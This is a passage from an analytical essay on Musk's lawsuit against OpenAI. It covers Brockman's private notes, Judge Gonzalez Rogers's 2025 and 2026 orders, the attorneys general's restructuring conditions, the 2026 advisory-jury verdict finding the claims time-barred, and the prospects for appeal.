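The others told Musk about some of what came next. On 31 January 2018 Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", but also that there was a "very large appetite for investments" and that Altman was working on a new way to raise money. In March, Zilis told Musk that Altman was considering letting a few large companies invest, with returns capped at 50 times their money. Altman sent Musk draft terms for OpenAI LP in August and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither, but on the day of the launch he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. OpenAI says Musk also turned down several offers of equity. This could mean that he disliked the new structure or merely that he wanted no part in it.

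In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. Scott could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". He had no part in founding OpenAI, but his remark shows how an informed outsider understood its public statements before anyone sued.

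### Brockman's private notes

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's personal files during the lawsuit and made them central to their argument that the reassurances were false. On 6 November 2017, after talking to Sutskever, Brockman wrote that their conclusion was "we truly want the b-corp". Further down he wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out".

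OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed longer extracts. It says that in October Zilis passed on Musk's terms for a commitment to the nonprofit. Musk would get two more board seats, and Brockman and Sutskever would promise not to poach staff or, for a time, quit. According to OpenAI, the two men thought it would be deceptive to accept and then set up a for-profit without Musk's approval, so they did not accept. OpenAI presents the sentence about a lie as a record of that decision.

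OpenAI's reading of that sentence is better than Musk's. Brockman wrote down what he could not say and why. He also told Musk that they would look for more donations within the nonprofit, and OpenAI did so for a time.

OpenAI's explanation fits other parts of the entry less well. Brockman expected Musk to say, "correctly", that Brockman and Sutskever "weren't honest with him in the end", because they still hoped for a for-profit, only without Musk. OpenAI says that Musk and his staff knew about the preference for a B-corp. If so, it is odd that Brockman wrote "correctly", unless Musk did not know that they wanted to go ahead without him. After the meeting with Musk, Brockman added that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He evidently felt that they owed Musk something, but his objection was to leaving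 Musk out. He did not write that OpenAI had to remain a nonprofit whatever Musk wanted.

Brockman's notes also discuss his own financial gain. In September he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and a few days after the November meeting he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". Musk knew at least the outline of this, because Brockman and Sutskever had admitted in their 20 September email that hopes of financial return had driven their decisions.

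In the November entry, Brockman also recorded Altman as saying that if the other two would not be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". Less than seven weeks earlier, Altman had told Musk that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, so the entry suggests that his enthusiasm was conditional. It cannot show that he was insincere when he wrote the May 2015 email.

Brockman defended the notes before the advisory jury, which later sided with OpenAI. He testified that he had never made a commitment to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*).

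### Selection, mood and missing conversations

Each side first published the parts of the record that suited it. In a court filing, Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted in 2017 that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". But the call notes that OpenAI later published show him asking how to "transition from non-profit to something" that was essentially philanthropic and also a "B-corp or C-corp". The filing's quotation also leaves out that he wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form". OpenAI's December 2024 post omits material too, blacking out a long passage directly below Brockman's July 2017 plan to start a for-profit the following year.

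Brockman had no reason to flatter anyone in his private notes, so they are more candid than the emails. But he was working out his thoughts as he wrote, and his mood changed within a single entry. On 6 November he was pleased to be in a "great position of power", then "not feeling so great about all of this", and by the end he thought the meeting with Musk could not have gone better. A sentence from such an entry may record a plan or only a passing worry.

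The founders also settled a lot by phone and in person, sometimes deliberately. In December 2018 Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware, but wrote that he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". The main evidence for anything Altman promised aloud, in 2015 or later, is the memory of people who have since faced each other in court.

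## What the courts decided in 2025 and 2026

Once the contract claims were gone, Musk's case depended on the law of charitable trusts. Unlike a contract, a charitable trust does not need an exchange. California courts require some property, a charitable purpose, and a sign that the person who handed over the property, called the settlor, intended to create a trust. Whoever holds the property must then use it for that purpose.

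This suited Musk, because he no longer had to find an offer, acceptance and consideration in the 2015 emails. He wanted as much as $134 billion in damages paid to OpenAI's own charitable arm, Fortune (2026) reported, and did not ask for his donations back. But he still had to show that he gave for a particular purpose and not simply to OpenAI.

### The order of March 2025

In late 2024 Musk asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit. He had to show that he would probably win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025 in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*.

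She listed the messages that Musk had submitted as evidence that he donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit. The list starts with the June 2015 exchange and omits the May email. Musk's lawyers presumably chose to leave that email out, which was sensible because Musk agreed only to a conversation in May, but to a plan in June.

Much of the list is weak evidence that Musk placed a condition on his donations. In December 2015 he congratulated the team on "a great beginning", and in February 2016 he complained that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Neither message mentions the nonprofit. His September 2017 ultimatum does, and Altman reassured him in reply, but Musk had already given most of his money by then.

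Gonzalez Rogers called the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence of donations on these terms. But she noted that, apart from the emails, no contract or "gifting document" set out conditions, and she cited evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. She concluded that his chance of proving a trust was a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

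She also refused Musk's three other requests, which concerned competition for investors, directors shared with Microsoft, and self-dealing. However, some of her remarks on the trust claim favoured him. She wrote that if there was a trust, the public interest and the balance of fairness would both support protecting it. She also wrote that Altman and Brockman had "made foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. That last remark is the closest she came in her 2025 and 2026 orders to stating that the founders promised something. But she made it while weighing fairness on an early record, just after quoting the certificate of incorporation, and it concerns personal enrichment, not open source or a permanent nonprofit.

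She offered to hold an early trial in autumn 2025 on the charitable trust claim and possibly the related contract claims. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said Musk would accept, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The trial began in April 2026.

### The attorneys general

Until 1964, only the attorney general could sue over a charitable trust in California. Musk asked the current attorney general, Rob Bonta, to join his lawsuit as a plaintiff. When Bonta did not respond, Musk named him as a defendant.

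Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, instead negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring. In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose it, on several conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had to keep control of the new for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, including the power to appoint and remove its directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before major governance changes.

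These terms protect the charity's purpose without requiring OpenAI to be a pure nonprofit or to open-source anything. How much independent control they secure is debatable. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* noted that the two boards were identical except for one person at the time of the trial. The attorneys general were supervising a charity, so they did not need to decide what Altman had promised Musk.

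### The order of January 2026

OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to decide the case without a trial, and she refused on 15 January 2026 (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

OpenAI first argued that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust. The 1959 Restatement, an influential summary of American trust law, did not let the donor who created a charitable trust sue to enforce it, but the current version does. Gonzalez Rogers followed the current version and also relied on a 2005 California case in which a donor who had paid for a professorship at UCLA could sue over the university's failure to fill it as agreed.

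OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had not paid it directly. He first gave through YC.org, Y Combinator's charity, which received money for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. He later used donor-advised funds, in which a sponsoring organisation legally owns the account and the donor recommends grants from it. His agreements with the sponsors stated that he was giving up control. Gonzalez Rogers held that he could still sue, because he had recommended the grants to OpenAI and the sponsors had made them.

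OpenAI's better argument was that Musk had made general gifts to a charity whose aims he shared. Under the Restatement, an outright gift to a charity for its "general purposes" creates no trust, but a gift for something specific, such as medical research, does create one. Musk said he had attached two terms to his gifts, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit.

Gonzalez Rogers found a genuine dispute about whether Musk had attached the two terms to his gifts. She reasoned that a gift's specific purpose can be something the charity already does, since a gift to a hospital for medical research still creates a trust. That answers OpenAI's legal point but does not show that Musk communicated any terms when he gave. As evidence of the two terms, she cited his own deposition. At this stage a judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion,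 so Musk only had to show that there was a genuine dispute for trial.

The order opens with an account of the founding that draws heavily on the 2015 correspondence. "After months of discussion", Gonzalez Rogers wrote, the founders concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. The phrase about Google comes from Altman's May email. He wrote it before those discussions, as a reason for asking Musk a question, so it is odd to present it as the founders' conclusion. She took the lines about safety and a foundation owning the technology from the June plan, but omitted Altman's sentence that left undecided what to open-source. She also quoted the certificate's open-source clause without its final words, "when applicable".

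The judge described the facts in this account as undisputed, but noted that the parties might disagree about their framing. The account is therefore useful evidence of how an informed judge understood the founding, though she did not reach it by weighing conflicting testimony.

The May email may also have played a part in her ruling. She cited exhibits as "some factual support" for Musk's claim that he attached conditions to his gifts, and one of them appears to be her source for the Google phrase. The email is weak support, since Altman wrote it and Musk's reply contained no conditions.

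### The trial of April and May 2026

On 24 April, three days before the trial began, Gonzalez Rogers let Musk drop his fraud claims. Musk kept his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against the OpenAI defendants, and his claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. The jury therefore no longer had to decide whether Altman was sincere when he made his assurances.

The jury would also be advisory. *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* (Berg, 2026) reported that all parties had agreed to this and to a separate remedies phase. Nine jurors heard more than twenty witnesses over eleven days. Gonzalez Rogers kept most argument about AI safety out of the courtroom, although fear of AI was one reason the founders had given for starting the laboratory.

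Musk testified first. He described OpenAI as a nonprofit "counterpoint" to Google's closed, profit-driven DeepMind, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Altman had also raised concerns about Google in his May email, but he did not mention profit or secrecy. The June plan was among the exhibits, but Musk's lawyers needed evidence that he had attached terms to his money, so they turned to messages from later in 2015.

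Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Musk had made his donations conditional on a specific nonprofit mission in an October message. In it, Musk insisted on discussing governance before funding something that might go in "the wrong direction". The message shows that Musk was thinking about conditions before he gave, but it contains none, and "the wrong direction" could refer to safety or control as easily as to profit.

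Law360 also reported that Altman wrote to Musk some weeks later about a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus", but Field's list of trial exhibits attributes that email to Musk. Musk is the more likely author, because the email's attack on DeepMind is typical of him. The email is therefore probably evidence of what Musk wanted rather than of what Altman promised. If Altman did write it, he came close to accepting Musk's condition.

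The sworn accounts of the promises conflicted. Musk said he had relied on the founding mission and the charter, but acknowledged that no contract governed his donation. Brockman denied ever committing to Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Altman testified about Musk's demands for control in 2017, which helps explain why the founders fell out but not what they had agreed two years earlier.

No document settled the conflict. Two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no decisive email, text message or contract. Gonzalez Rogers said the trial would depend on whom the jurors believed.

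Both sides built their closing arguments around credibility, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Molo, for Musk, told the jurors that if they could not trust Altman, the defendants "cannot win". That did not follow, because Musk had to prove his case, and even if Altman was dishonest, that would not by itself show that Musk had attached terms to his gifts. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, called Musk "the witness whom no document and no other witness corroborates". She also overstated her case, because his September 2017 email explicitly tied further funding to the nonprofit.

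OpenAI's lawyers also repeated that the donations were too general to create a trust. They pointed to the nonprofit's roughly $200 billion stake in the for-profit as evidence that the charity had gained from the change. Musk's side replied that OpenAI had moved its staff and intellectual property out of the nonprofit, and that Brockman now held a $30 billion stake.

### The verdict and the deadline

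On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict form had eight questions, and the first for each main claim was whether the statute of limitations barred it. The jurors answered yes for both breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. As Chakraborty explained in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, they then followed the form's instructions and skipped the remaining questions, including whether Musk had proved his claims.

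Because the jury found that Musk's claims were filed too late, it did not decide whether a founding promise existed, whether his gifts created a trust, or whether anyone breached it.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding and that a brief written ruling would follow.

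Musk filed the federal suit on 5 August 2024. The limitation period for breach of charitable trust was three years, so that claim was late if he discovered the alleged breach, or should have, before 5 August 2021. For unjust enrichment, the January order set a two-year period, which would move the cut-off to August 2022. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026) gave August 2021 as the cut-off for all the claims against OpenAI. On either date, the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims would both fail if he knew before August 2021. Musk added Microsoft to the case in November 2024, so the cut-off for the claim against Microsoft was November 2021.

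OpenAI relied on what Musk knew at three points:

- **2017.** Musk said in his deposition that he had started to suspect he was "being swindled", and he stopped his quarterly payments.
- **2018 and 2019.** Altman sent him the draft terms of OpenAI LP and later its draft announcement, and Musk responded to the public launch in March 2019. In July 2019 Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment.
- **2020.** In September Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He made his last payment the same month.

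Musk answered that his suspicions did not count as discovery, and that Altman and Brockman had reassured him after he raised his doubts in 2017. He said OpenAI changed gradually and hid the extent of the change. The draft announcement of March 2019 said investors "should never expect a profit", but the cap on their returns was above $250 billion. OpenAI also moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property, and all its employees, to the for-profit. In January Gonzalez Rogers had found no evidence that Altman told Musk about the size of the cap or the transfer. Musk dated his discovery to Microsoft's $10 billion deal, which closed in January 2023, though at trial he placed it in late 2022.

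These gaps in what Musk knew explain why the question needed a trial, but the evidence from 2020 is still hard for him to overcome. Someone who believed he had funded an open nonprofit and now thought Microsoft had captured it had good reason to investigate before August 2021.

Musk's theory of the founding made the problem worse. If the founders had promised a pure nonprofit, OpenAI broke that promise when it announced OpenAI LP in March 2019, and Musk sued more than two years too late. He could avoid this by arguing, as he had in his first complaint, that the promise allowed a for-profit subsidiary within limits. The breach could then have come as late as 2023, but he would have had to prove what limits the founders had set, and the 2015 emails mention none.

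Withdrawing his first suit probably made no difference to whether Musk sued in time. Even if the three-year limit were counted back from his state court filing in February 2024, the cut-off would have been February 2021, still after every event on OpenAI's list.

### Reactions and the appeal

Musk said that the judge and jury had ruled only on "a calendar technicality". He maintained that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity: "The only question is WHEN they did it!" No court has found that they stole a charity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as "a fig leaf". He had agreed to the advisory jury. Molo said he respected the decision but saw strong grounds for appeal.

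William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, welcomed the result and called the suit the work of a competitor who had not got his way. Local News Matters reported that Savitt's clients were happy even though the verdict did not settle whether they had stayed true to the mission.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thought successful grounds for appeal would be rare because the time limit for suing is usually a clear rule. Appeals courts also seldom overturn a trial court's findings of fact, such as when Musk should have discovered the breach.

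The advisory jury complicates an appeal by Musk. The jury researcher Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that its verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. A judge who uses an advisory jury must make her own findings, so an appeal would test Gonzalez Rogers's reasons for accepting the verdict. Even if Musk won the appeal, the usual result would be further proceedings on the trust claim, not a ruling that the founders had made him a promise.

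An appeal normally must wait until the trial court has resolved every claim. Molo planned to ask for permission to appeal sooner, because Gonzalez Rogers had left Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for a later phase. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that in July Musk won an order that could lead to a hearing of the antitrust claims. Those claims concern OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft and competition in the AI industry, so they are unlikely to settle what Altman and Musk agreed in 2015.
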